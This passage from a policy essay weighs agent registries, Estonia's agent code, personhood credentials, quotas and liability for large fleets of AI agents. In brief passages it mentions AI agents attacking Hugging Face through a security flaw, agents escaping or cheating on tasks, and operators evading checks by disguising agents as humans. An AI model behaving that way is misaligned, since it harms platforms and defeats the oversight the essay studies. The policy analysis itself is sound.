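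The design suits a person with one agent better than a person with thousands, because each agent registers and receives its own identifier. If 5,000 agents present unrelated identifiers to a forum, the forum cannot tell whether they belong to one operator or to 5,000 customers with one agent each. The registry's records link the agents to their operator, but the forum would have to request that information.

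The registry could instead give each *person* one identifier per platform. All 5,000 agents would then show the forum the same string, and a shop would see a different string for the same fleet. The forum still would not know the operator's name, but it could see everything the fleet had done there and suspend all the agents. The operator would lose some privacy, which seems fair for someone running 5,000 agents in one place.

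Due process also costs money. A victim who has lost $200 will not go to court to learn an operator's name if the application costs more than that. Registration therefore helps the victims of small harms only if someone, such as a regulator, can act for many of them at once, or if the registry counts complaints by operator. If each victim of the hypothetical fleet complained, such a registry would have 70 complaints against one person within a week.

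### Sub-agents and copies

An exact copy of an agent includes its private key, so the copy's signatures lead to the same operator, which is enough for a lawsuit. But the operator cannot tell from the signature which copy went wrong, and revoking the key stops all of them. If an outsider obtains a copy, that copy will sign in the original operator's name.

It is safer for the agent to issue each copy or sub-agent its own credential, which carries fewer permissions and expires soon. A platform that receives a request from the sub-agent checks who signed its credential, then who signed the signer's credential, and so on up to the registry. The sub-agent has the same operator as its parent and does not need to register separately.

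Hadfield and colleagues say a protocol should track how agents descend from one another and what each may do, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A central registry could hardly enrol agents that last only milliseconds. If each agent in the fleet started 100 sub-agents, as Kimi K2.5 can, a single round of tasks would add half a million names to the registry.

Agents can also merge. This makes no difference to thin identity when both parents belong to the same operator, but otherwise the merged agent has two operators, and one will escape accountability if the registry records only the other.

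### Who would insist on an identifier?

Registering makes an operator easier to sue, so a careless operator is unlikely to volunteer. Hadfield and colleagues think their system could start without new legislation or a new government body if companies adopted existing and proposed standards. They want requirements to rise with the stakes, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent might have to provide more information before it rented AI chips or ordered the synthesis of biological material. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, has proposed three tiers, with a bond required in the highest.

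A bank has good reason to ask for an identifier because it may bear the loss when a payment goes wrong. A forum has less reason, because when an agent falsely accuses someone there, the loss falls on that person, who has no say in whether the forum checks credentials. A forum that advertises how many agents it has, as Moltbook did, would even lose something by turning unregistered ones away. Voluntary registration is therefore likely to spread first where the party dealing with the agent is at risk, and to leave bystanders largely unprotected. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient for their own scheme and turn to legal mandates.

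### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would make registration a condition of access to large platforms. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's main purpose is to promote competition by requiring large platforms to let customers use agents they choose to shop, post and manage accounts. The providers of those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

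The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a "registry for trusted AI agents". Under the June draft of the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), however, the provider registers rather than each agent, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes S. 5051 in the same way. The draft counts any user who runs an agent on their own behalf as a provider, so the operator of the hypothetical fleet would register once. It lets a user designate "1 or more" agents and sets no maximum, although platforms could charge reasonable fees for heavy use.

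Registration might not reveal much, since the FTC could let providers register by attesting that they comply. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

The penalty for misconduct, however, does apply to a whole fleet. Under the draft, the FTC would write rules for deregistering a provider if any of its agents had violated the Act's duties, and platforms could turn away unregistered providers' agents. One agent's misconduct could thus shut out all 5,000 of the operator's agents, a much stronger sanction than a ban on one account.

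But most of the duties protect the agent's own user. An agent must not harm that user, misuse their data or depart from their instructions. An operator who runs a fleet on their own behalf is also its user, so these duties mainly protect the operator from their own agents. They do little for a stranger whom one of the agents falsely accuses. The draft lets a platform exclude an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity. But a platform that applied this test to each agent separately would rarely exclude any of the hypothetical fleet, since nearly every agent in it has a clean record.

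The draft covers one case that a chain of credentials cannot settle, where an agent delegates work to another company's agent. The user would have to authorise this expressly and specifically, and be able to withdraw the authorisation. The second agent would then owe the same duties as the first.

Agents would also have to keep real-time records of what they do for the user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready, because nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent acted as it did, and because harm arising from several interacting agents can be impossible to trace to one of them. This makes it much harder to judge whether an agent was loyal to its user. It matters less for thin identity, which needs a record of what the agent did and for whom, but not why.

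Goodman also worries about who would keep the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and Goodman thinks the registration requirement may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. The agency's independence matters because it could shut a provider's agents out of the largest platforms by striking the provider off the register.

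According to Davis Wright Tremaine, S. 5051 does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority, or determine when an agent can legally bind its user. A victim who found the operator through the FTC's register would still have to rely on negligence, contract or some other ordinary claim to recover losses.

The bill also has gaps. The June draft applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill gives agents a separate way to access a platform and does not address agents that control a person's browser and act as that person. An operator who wanted to avoid registration could have the agents use the ordinary website. The bill was before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when the firm wrote.

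### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to add agents to a national identity system that nearly everyone in the country already uses. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal by the advisory board Eesti.ai to create digital identities for AI agents. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says agents would act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits. An owner might allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document, or make payments up to a certain sum. Without such limits, people who want an agent's help may have to give it access to all their services and data. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

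Estonia's plan to issue ID codes to AI agents involves no new rights or legal personhood for them, according to Ilves (2026) in *Built for Delegation*. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, was giving a personal account and not official policy, but it is the clearest description of the design. He was replying to misreadings of the announcement, such as a Bloomberg headline that said Estonia would grant legal rights to bots. The announcement was easy to misread because Michal had called the new identity "an AI personal identification code", which sounds as if the agent would become a kind of person. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) quotes the post in which he used the phrase.

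Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registries, banks and pharmacies all use to refer to that person. The code is not secret. Ilves calls it an address rather than a lock, because acting as that person also requires their identity card or phone and its passcodes. A system of mandates built on these codes records who has given authority to whom, for what and until when. An accountant can file a company's taxes under their own identity, with only the rights the company has granted. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone.

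When software does the accountant's job, the tax office sees only the owner's login. It cannot tell that the owner is absent or what the owner has allowed the software to do. In the design Ilves describes, a person would obtain a second code from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9, and attach mandates to it. The second code would not belong to any particular agent, so a person running dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day could use the same code for all of them.

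The draft law became narrower over the following months. The original plan let both people and companies register agents, and let each person register several, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR. By late October, the draft let only individuals register agents, one each. The government planned to see how that worked before going further.

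Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised the ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with an Estonian identity card. Ansper warned that if people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection, the whole system could become less secure.

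This objection concerns accountability as well as security. An agent code does not show who entered it unless a strong signature comes with it. Without one, somebody could enter another person's code, and the victim of a harmful act would then find an official record naming an innocent person. That would be worse than having no register, because a court might well trust the record.

According to Daily Baltic, no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, though this did not amount to a refusal. The only state body that had approved it was the State Chancellery, which supports the government's work. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that soon afterwards, on 12 November, the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to *Правительство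 одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), an article in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business publication in Estonia. The bill still needs a vote in parliament to become law.

A separate state project, RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, examines how a public service can verify an agent's authority, allow only the appropriate actions and keep responsibility clear. A code is of little use until the services that receive it can do those things.

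"One agent each" could mean one piece of software or one code. Under the first reading, an honest operator of 5,000 agents could register only one and would have no way to declare the rest. Under the second, all 5,000 could act through the same code, and every service would see that they belonged to the same person. The second reading fits Ilves's description and a remark by Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, that the codes would not give agents their own identities but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. A single code for any number of agents is also clearly better for holding the operator of a fleet to account.

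### Which fleets registration would catch

The three schemes differ in what they register and in how hard they press an operator to do it.

| Scheme | Who registers | What the register holds | Number of agents | If the operator does not register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Each agent, through a responsible person or company | The link to that person or company, and a profile of the agent | No limit | Each counterparty decides whether to deal with the agent |
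| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The provider, including a user who runs their own agents | The provider's registration, possibly by self-attestation | One or more per user | Large platforms may refuse the agents access |
| Estonia's agent code | An individual | A code linked to that person | One per person, perhaps covering many agents | The agents have no code of their own to act under |

The operator of the declared fleet would register it under any of them. The operator already tells each platform which agents are theirs, so registration mostly saves time, for instance by giving a victim one place to ask. It does not add to the operator's $100,000.

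Registration would make the most difference with a carelessly run fleet, because an investigator would no longer have to search payment and hosting records for its operator. If the platforms the fleet uses refused unregistered agents, the operator would have to register to keep it running. An optional scheme would achieve much less, because operators who don't read their own logs are unlikely to register voluntarily.

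The operator of the disguised fleet would not declare that the visitors are agents. As long as a platform admits people without a credential, an agent can pass as one of them. To prevent this, the platform would have to ask its human visitors to prove that they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge would burden people who have no agents. Agents that get in through a security flaw, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, can bypass the credential check without passing as human.

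Even if every visitor had to show a credential, a disguised operator could pay other people to register the agents in their names. The price depends on how many agents each person may register. With no limit, the operator needs only one willing stranger to register all 5,000 agents, but with a limit of one agent per person, the operator needs 5,000 strangers.

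## The view that limits should count people, not agents

Knowing who runs each agent does not prevent harm that comes from the number of agents. A forum owner could know exactly who sent each of 5,000 agents and still let all 5,000 vote. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rules, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). One such comment would have been a nuisance at most. A similar problem affects votes, reviews, free trials, grant applications and concert tickets, because each extra claim by one person leaves less for everyone else. The proposed remedy is to limit claims per person, however many agents the person runs.

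### Quotas per account and quotas per person

Suppose a site allows each account 20 posts a day. An operator with 5,000 accounts can make 100,000 posts a day, and can raise that total by opening more accounts. If the site instead allows each person 20 posts a day, the operator can make only 20, regardless of how many accounts they have.

To hold the fleet to 20 posts a day by tightening the account limit instead, the site would have to allow each account only one post every 250 days, and its honest users would leave.

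Suppose one person operates K agents, each with its own account, in a poll with N honest voters. The operator casts K/(N + K) of the votes if each account gets one vote, and 1/(N + 1) if each person gets one vote. With 5,000 agents and 20,000 honest voters, those shares are 20% and 0.005%. If the honest voters split 55 to 45, the winning margin is 2,000 votes, so an operator with one vote per account can reverse the result with 2,001 agents, fewer than half of the fleet.

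A cap on the number of agents, such as the one-agent rule in Estonia's draft, works less well than a cap on what they do. A single agent can post as much as a thousand if nothing limits its posts, and it may start sub-agents that nobody counted.

Per-person limits suit some harms much better than others. If a limit cut the hypothetical fleet from a million actions a day to 10,000, the expected number of harmful acts would fall from ten a day to one every ten days, but the operator would also lose 99% of the agents' useful work. For false accusations and misdirected payments, a filter that catches the errors is clearly better than a limit on all actions.

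### How a personhood credential works

A site can apply a per-person limit only if it can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. It could ask everyone for a passport, but then it would learn far more than it needs, and AI can now fake a convincing selfie with a matching document. A personhood credential lets the site count people without learning who they are. In the scheme that Adler and colleagues describe, it works like this:

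1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, by showing something that software cannot produce by itself. This might be a visit in person, or a document that once required a visit.
2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, and then issues one.
3. When the person signs up for a service, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the holder has a valid credential and has not used up the allowance at this service.
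4. The service stores a pseudonym that this credential produces only there. Another service receives a different pseudonym from the same person.
5. The credential expires, or the issuer checks the holder again from time to time, so that a stolen or sold credential does not work for ever.

The device can compute the pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the name of the service, using a function that nobody can run backwards. Engineers call the result a nullifier. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* explains that a person who repeats an action always produces the same nullifier, so a second vote shows up as a repeat. A different action produces a different nullifier, and nobody can trace either back to the person's identity.

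This credential protects privacy better than a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which a registry can trace to a person. Adler and colleagues want a person's activity to stay unlinkable even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. However, this means the credential does not tell a victim who the person is. They acknowledge that a lawsuit needs an identifiable principal and that a credential alone does not supply one.

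A platform can suspend the holder of a credential. If all 5,000 agents worked on one forum under one pseudonym, the first day's harmful acts would all count against one holder, and the moderators could suspend the whole fleet. The operator could return under a new name only by renting someone else's credential.

The rule is one credential per person *per issuer*. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who may take part online. If a site accepts m issuers, the operator can get up to mq. Five issuers would raise the operator's 20 posts to 100, still a thousandth of what 5,000 separate accounts would get. A corrupt issuer is a greater danger, because it could issue itself unlimited credentials.

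A site can also allow more than one account per person. Adler and colleagues suggest that it could let each holder have three, with no visible connection between them. They also imagine a video-avatar company that limits how many avatars one person may authorise across all of their accounts. The total only has to be finite and enforceable by the site.

The same arrangement extends to agents. A person could delegate a credential to an agent to prove that somebody real is behind it. Adler and colleagues add that credentials could link several agents to one principal without naming the principal. If a site counts by that link, the principal's agents all share one quota. The link is useful even without a quota. On an auction site, a buyer might send several agents with insultingly low offers to make the seller lose confidence in the price. The seller will not be fooled if the link shows that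 one person sent them all.

A site can't enforce a limit per person just by checking that each agent has a human behind it. A draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026 describes a record showing that a verified person heads an agent's chain of delegation. A site with 5,000 such records would know that every agent had an owner, but to enforce the limit it would also need to know whether the records concerned one person or 5,000.

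### AgentKit

The most developed system of this kind comes from World (formerly Worldcoin), a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded. To enrol, a person goes to an Orb, a device that scans their irises to check that they have not enrolled before. In March 2026 World launched a beta version of AgentKit, which lets enrolled people delegate their proof to agents (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*).

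The operator first registers each agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, which World wrote for the agents themselves, describes the next steps. When the agent requests something from a website, the website responds with a demand for payment and a challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's private key and sends it back, by default within five minutes. The website checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous code for the human. The website can then offer free access, a discount, or a free trial of N requests "per human, not per agent".

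Exa, which sells web search to AI agents, uses the free trial. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, each verified person gets 100 free searches and 100 free requests for web page contents a month, shared among all of that person's agents. The hypothetical operator would therefore get 200 free requests a month. If Exa gave the same allowance to each agent, the fleet would get a million.

After that the agents pay, as unregistered agents do from the start. Exa limits only the subsidy, so an operator with money can still send as many requests as they like. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, likewise reserves its better browsers for agents with a human behind them but also serves agents that pay. The free-access mode has no limit, so one person could register 5,000 wallets and all of them would get in.

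World has also shown a stricter use. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a demonstration with 500 hats to give away, limited to one per verified human regardless of how many agents that person ran. Per-person limits best fit cases like this giveaway.

Few websites could require users to prove they are distinct humans today. World had verified nearly 18 million people when it launched AgentKit, about one in 450 worldwide. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that the company had struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World has since moved into banking, where its new tools include checks on AI agents. But in October people still had to visit an Orb to prove they were distinct humans, according to EconoTimes'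 *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

Low coverage also weakens an argument for leaving the proof voluntary. Adler and colleagues expect that if trustworthy operators can prove that they stand behind their agents, most will, and everyone will start to distrust agents that come without proof. That may happen once most people have a credential, but while hardly anyone does, people can infer almost nothing about an agent from the lack of one. Credentials that rest on official documents would spread faster, but Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification. A site that required such a credential would exclude those people along with the fleets.

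### A fleet spread over many services

Suppose the operator spreads the 5,000 agents over 500 services, with ten on each. On each service, the operator is one person with ten agents, which is unremarkable. If every service has a per-person limit of q, the operator gets 500q in total, and nobody can calculate that total if the operator's pseudonyms can't be linked across services.

Often this does no harm. A forum's poll is safe as long as the operator has only one vote in it, whatever the agents do elsewhere. But some harm builds up across services, as when one person praises the same bad product on fifty shopping sites, or claims the same disaster relief from fifty agencies. In these cases, protecting the operator's privacy conflicts with protecting everyone else.

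World's products differ in how easily websites can link one person's activity. The fourth version of its identity system, released in April 2026, creates a one-time token for each service so that websites cannot match their records, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. AgentKit seems more revealing. As Exa describes it, a website finds the code for the human by looking up the agent's wallet in AgentBook. Two websites that looked up two wallets belonging to one person would apparently get the same code and could match their records. That would make a registered fleet of agents easier to spot, but it would expose an ordinary user with two agents just as much.

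IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft standard, describes credentials that protect privacy better than a pseudonym does. A person can present a credential a limited number of times, and the website cannot link the presentations to each other. A forum could therefore limit somebody to 20 posts a day without knowing which posts were theirs. But moderators who found one abusive post could not use the credential to find that person's other 19.

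A compromise is possible because a nullifier depends on the name of the action. Fifty relief agencies could agree to use one name for one purpose, say "2027 flood relief". Anyone who applied to two of them would produce the same code twice, and the agencies would learn nothing about the applicant's dealings elsewhere. But getting fifty organisations to agree is difficult. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that when agents operate on the open internet, with no central authority, the available controls move beyond the reach of any one organisation. A government can tell its own agencies to share a name, but nobody has that authority over fifty competing shops, and a shop that profits from good reviews may not want to know that several came from the same person.

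### Making each identity cost something

A site that cannot count people can still attach a burden to each new account. The classic analysis is *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick. In their model, strangers meet repeatedly in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Reputation attaches to a name, but anyone can drop a bad name and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record. As long as names are free, no other arrangement in the model sustains much more cooperation. The drawback is that everyone treats honest newcomers as suspects too.

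Agents make it easier to meet the requirements that sites set for new accounts. On English Wikipedia, for example, an account must usually be four days old and have made ten edits before it can edit certain protected pages. Doing this by hand is tedious for one account and would be unbearable for 5,000, but an operator can have 5,000 agents make ten harmless edits each and wait out the four days.

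Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee. Suppose a new account costs c and earns its operator b a day after running costs, and that on any given day there is a chance h that the site closes it. The account lasts 1/h days on average and earns b/h over its life. A fleet stops paying when

c ≥ b/h.

If a bad account earns 10 cents a day and has a 1% chance of being closed each day, it earns $10 on average before it is closed, so a $10 fee removes the profit. If better detection raises that chance to 5%, a $2 fee is enough.

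This condition does not depend on K. A fee that makes one false account unprofitable also makes 5,000 unprofitable, but if the fee is too low, all 5,000 remain profitable. At 20 cents a day, the operator would spend $50,000 on fees and earn $100,000. The size of the fleet matters only when extra accounts stop being useful, as in a vote. Reversing the poll described above takes 2,001 votes, which would cost $20,010 at $10 each. Nobody would spend that on a poll about a film, but someone might on a poll that decided how to divide a large fund.

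Honest people must pay the same fee, which keeps out anyone who values an account at less than c. A fee therefore works only if honest users value an account more than a cheat does. Adler and colleagues doubt that this holds where it matters most, because fees are hardest on people with low incomes and do too little to deter the most profitable abuse.

A deposit is easier on well-behaved users, who get it back. At 5% interest, a $100 deposit costs an honest user $5 a year, while a cheat whom the site catches loses the whole $100. The hypothetical operator, who has $100,000, could open at most 1,000 such accounts at once. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scheme for agents on public blockchains, which would commit collateral to an agent's actions in advance. They assume that an attacker there can register identities and copy models at negligible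 cost. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) consider such bonds a weaker guarantee than cryptographic proof, though perhaps acceptable for agents that assist people in low-risk tasks. Someone also has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and that should not be the platform if it keeps the money.

Sites could also require agents to do computation. An IETF draft would let a site ask an agent for payment "or other economic work" before serving it. People have tried this idea on email, with each sender solving a small puzzle for every message. Using data from a large internet provider, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton found in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop significant numbers of legitimate senders. Fleets make the problem worse because their operators already buy computing in bulk and most people do not.

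Friedman and Resnick preferred to avoid fees and dues. They proposed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. An intermediary would issue each person one pseudonym for each area of activity, using encryption to hide who held which. Personhood credentials are a later version of the same idea. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a research engineer at the World Foundation argues for combining a price with a credential in ticket sales. The combination makes sense because a price alone favours rich touts, while a credential alone lets everyone enter for free, including people who only mean to resell.

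### What platforms require now

Large platforms already have rules about how many accounts one person may run. These rules vary widely, and most were written before AI agents became common.

| Platform | Accounts per person | Disclosure of automation | Operator's name | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Normally one, plus openly declared alternatives and approved bots | A bot needs its own account, marked as a bot | The operator's username | About one edit every ten seconds, or every five for urgent tasks |
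| GitHub | One free personal account and one free machine account | A machine account may do only automated work | A valid email address; a real name is optional | Generally 5,000 requests an hour per user through its programming interface |
| Reddit | Several | Software must identify itself to Reddit when it connects | The developer's username | 100 requests a minute for each free client |
| X | Several, if they do not duplicate one another | Bots that use its programming interface must say what they are | Whoever is responsible for the bot | A daily cap on posts for each account |
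| Facebook (Meta) | One personal account | Automated data collection needs Meta's permission | The name the person uses in everyday life | No single published rate |

Wikipedia's bot policy is the strictest about fleets. An operator must describe the task, explain how the bot works and usually run a trial before a group of experienced volunteers approves it, and stays responsible for every edit. At one edit every ten seconds, a bot makes at most 8,640 a day, so one bot would need nearly four months to perform the million actions that the hypothetical fleet performs in a day. The policy on "sockpuppets", or deceptive extra accounts, covers the disguised fleet. People may have a second account for a good reason, such as security on a public computer, but may not use it to vote twice or to make a view look more popular than it is.

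On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, a human must accept the terms on behalf of a machine account and is responsible for what it does. Software may not register accounts by itself. GitHub's hourly limit on requests is close to a per-person limit, because requests from tools acting for a user generally count towards the same total. The hypothetical fleet would need about 42,000 requests an hour, more than eight times the standard allowance. GitHub's terms also forbid sharing access tokens to get around the limit.

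Reddit and X focus less on how many accounts a person has than on how the person uses them together. Reddit users may keep several accounts, but may not vote on the same post with more than one or use another account to return after a ban. X forbids using multiple accounts to inflate a post's popularity. Both companies accept, as Adler and colleagues do, that one person can have several honest identities. But under X's per-account limits, the total number of posts allowed grows with the fleet, as Kq does. At X's long-standing ceiling of 2,400 posts a day per account, 5,000 accounts could publish 12 million posts a day.

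Meta's rule for Facebook comes nearest to one person, one account, and asks for the most identifying information in return.

Without something like a personhood credential, a platform can apply a per-person rule only to people it can recognise. The declared operator can comply with all of these rules, but the careless operator probably breaks several without noticing, and the disguised operator breaks them on purpose.

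### Operators with a good reason to run many agents

One objection is that per-person limits punish size, even though size is not wrong in itself. A travel service that checks prices for 5,000 customers, a company that answers customers' questions and a volunteer who repairs broken links all need to make far more requests than one person would by hand. Laurie and Clayton's finding that some honest email senders were as active as spammers suggests that the problem is real.

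The seriousness of the objection depends on what is being limited. Nobody has a legitimate need for 5,000 votes in a poll or 5,000 free trials, so a strict limit there doesn't harm honest operators. Requests to a server are different, because a large user can pay for the load. Exa offers a sensible model by giving each person a free allowance and charging for everything beyond it. GitHub does something similar by limiting only free accounts.

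For the travel service, the fair unit is the customer. In agency law terms, its 5,000 customers are 5,000 principals. If each delegated a credential to the service, each search would count against the quota of the person who wanted it. An operator who runs 5,000 agents for their own benefit would still have one quota. But every customer would need a credential, and the service might make up tasks for customers who had asked for nothing.

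Per-person limits are harder to apply to companies, because an iris scan can't verify a company. If each company gets its own quota, one operator can register fifty companies and get fifty quotas. If companies get none, their agents have to use the personal quotas of staff, and a firm that replaces its staff with agents loses the quotas those agents need. GitHub's terms treat a legal entity like a person and allow it one free account, which works fairly well because a company can buy more.

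Some operators have a good purpose but no customers and little money, like the volunteer who repairs links. A platform could grant them a larger quota if they disclose who they are and what their agents do. Wikipedia does this with its bots, and financial regulators similarly attach extra duties to traders who send orders very fast. But people have to judge each request, which is slow. Wikipedia's volunteers can study one bot at a time, but they could not study requests from 5,000 operators, especially if agents had written them.

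## The view that someone other than the operator should answer

Registration and per-person limits leave the operator to pay for any remaining harm. If each harmful act causes $200 of harm, the hypothetical fleet causes $2,000 a day, and an operator with $100,000 would run out on the fiftieth day. Some people would therefore put legal duties on the providers that supply the agents and the platforms where the agents act. Others would give the agents a company of their own, with assets that a victim could claim.

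### What providers and platforms can see

Providers and platforms can often notice a fleet, stop it and pay for the harm it does. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so all of the fleet's million daily actions pass through them and are billed to a customer. A platform has records only of what happens on its own site. This difference matters most for the disguised fleet, whose agents look like 5,000 unrelated users on a forum. If they all run on one account, the provider's records show a single customer making about twelve requests a second, day and night.

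Liability would give these companies a reason to check who sent the agents. A forum, for example, would check more carefully if it had to pay for false accusations. Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop expected platforms that bear liability to restrict what agents can do and to demand strict identification.

In the United States, however, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a forum from claims over what its users post. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. But a platform that counted violations by account would find no frequent offenders in the hypothetical fleet.

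### Customer checks for heavy users

A bank has to establish who a customer is before it opens an account. An AI provider could do the same for anyone whose use passes some threshold, and record who they are, how to reach them and roughly what their agents are for. Casual chatbot users would not be checked. OpenAI introduced something similar in April 2025, when it began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its more advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

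A threshold per account is easy to avoid. If the check began at 100,000 actions a day, an operator could stay below it by spreading the fleet over 11 accounts. A provider therefore needs a way to recognise the same person across accounts to identify heavy users.

Hadfield and colleagues wrote about how to stop rogue agents from accumulating money. They are sceptical about extending bank-style checks across the economy, which they think would be onerous and hard to apply effectively or uniformly. They would rather start with the models, which AI companies could train to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to. Their point about uniformity also applies to fleets of agents, because an operator who dislikes the checks will look for a provider that doesn't have them.

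### Monitoring and suspension

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing that the customer's fleet is doing harm. Suppose the provider runs every action through a filter that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If the fleet takes ten harmful actions and about a million harmless ones on a typical day, the filter would flag nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. If the provider suspended customers based on these alerts, it would soon suspend almost everyone with a large fleet.

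Some harm would also get past any filter. A payment to the wrong account looks just like a payment to the right one unless the provider knows who was owed the money.

Complaints are much better evidence. Ten complaints in one day about the same customer would stand out, even if each concerned a different agent. But victims usually complain to the platform, which may not know whose model the agent runs on. The platform would have to pass the complaint on, along with something that identifies the agent, so this kind of monitoring works best alongside some form of registration.

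A provider can stop all 5,000 agents at once, which no forum can do. Doing so would also stop the 999,990 actions a day that harm nobody. A mistaken suspension could ruin a business that depends on its agents, so a duty to suspend ought to come with a quick appeal.

Hadfield and colleagues also describe a "model deployment card", a report that an AI company might publish every quarter on how its models behave in use. It could give rates of misuse, cheating on tasks and attempts by agents to escape. The companies already have most of this data. The card would help a regulator or an insurer compare providers, but it would not show which customer was responsible for a particular harm.

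### Liability for developers

Arbel and colleagues recommend Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a proposal that puts the risk on developers. Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and hold developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. Because a catastrophe might bankrupt the developer or leave no court to hear the case, he would allow punitive damages after a smaller accident if it showed that the developer had been running a risk too large to insure.

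Weil is concerned with disasters, and a court might well refuse to call the hypothetical fleet's errors abnormally dangerous. Strict liability for providers would still be useful here, because it would make the operator pay in advance for harm that it could not afford to compensate afterward. A provider that had to compensate every victim would raise the price of each action by at least the expected loss, a fifth of a cent, and the fleet's bill would rise by $730,000 a year. Since the fleet earns only $250,000, the operator would shut down all or most of it without anyone going to court.

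But if the provider charges every customer the same surcharge, an operator who installs the $50,000 check from the negligence example would spare victims $292,000 a year without lowering its own bill. To reward such precautions, the provider would have to set prices by each customer's record, as car insurers do, and so would need to know which customers caused which harms.

American law is some way from this. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. Srinivasan (2026) observes that both California's AB 316 and the EU's AI Act assume that one party develops a system and another deploys it, which leaves gaps when an agent in use does something nobody contemplated when designing it. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to act before the courts have to improvise, by requiring records that make agents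 traceable. In criminal law, prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, and an article in Just Security says that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects its developers.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather leave accountability for AI agents to lawsuits than write new rules. Experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, and members of Congress were drafting bills in October.

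Ramakrishnan (2026) objects to relying on lawsuits alone. Society depends heavily on the leading developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models, and Ramakrishnan considers governing them through liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse." A developer that looks hard for dangers and records what it finds produces evidence that claimants can use against it. Strict liability reduces this problem because claimants would not need to show what the developer knew, but punitive damages could bring it back. Ramakrishnan would have government bodies or neutral experts check developers' work in advance.

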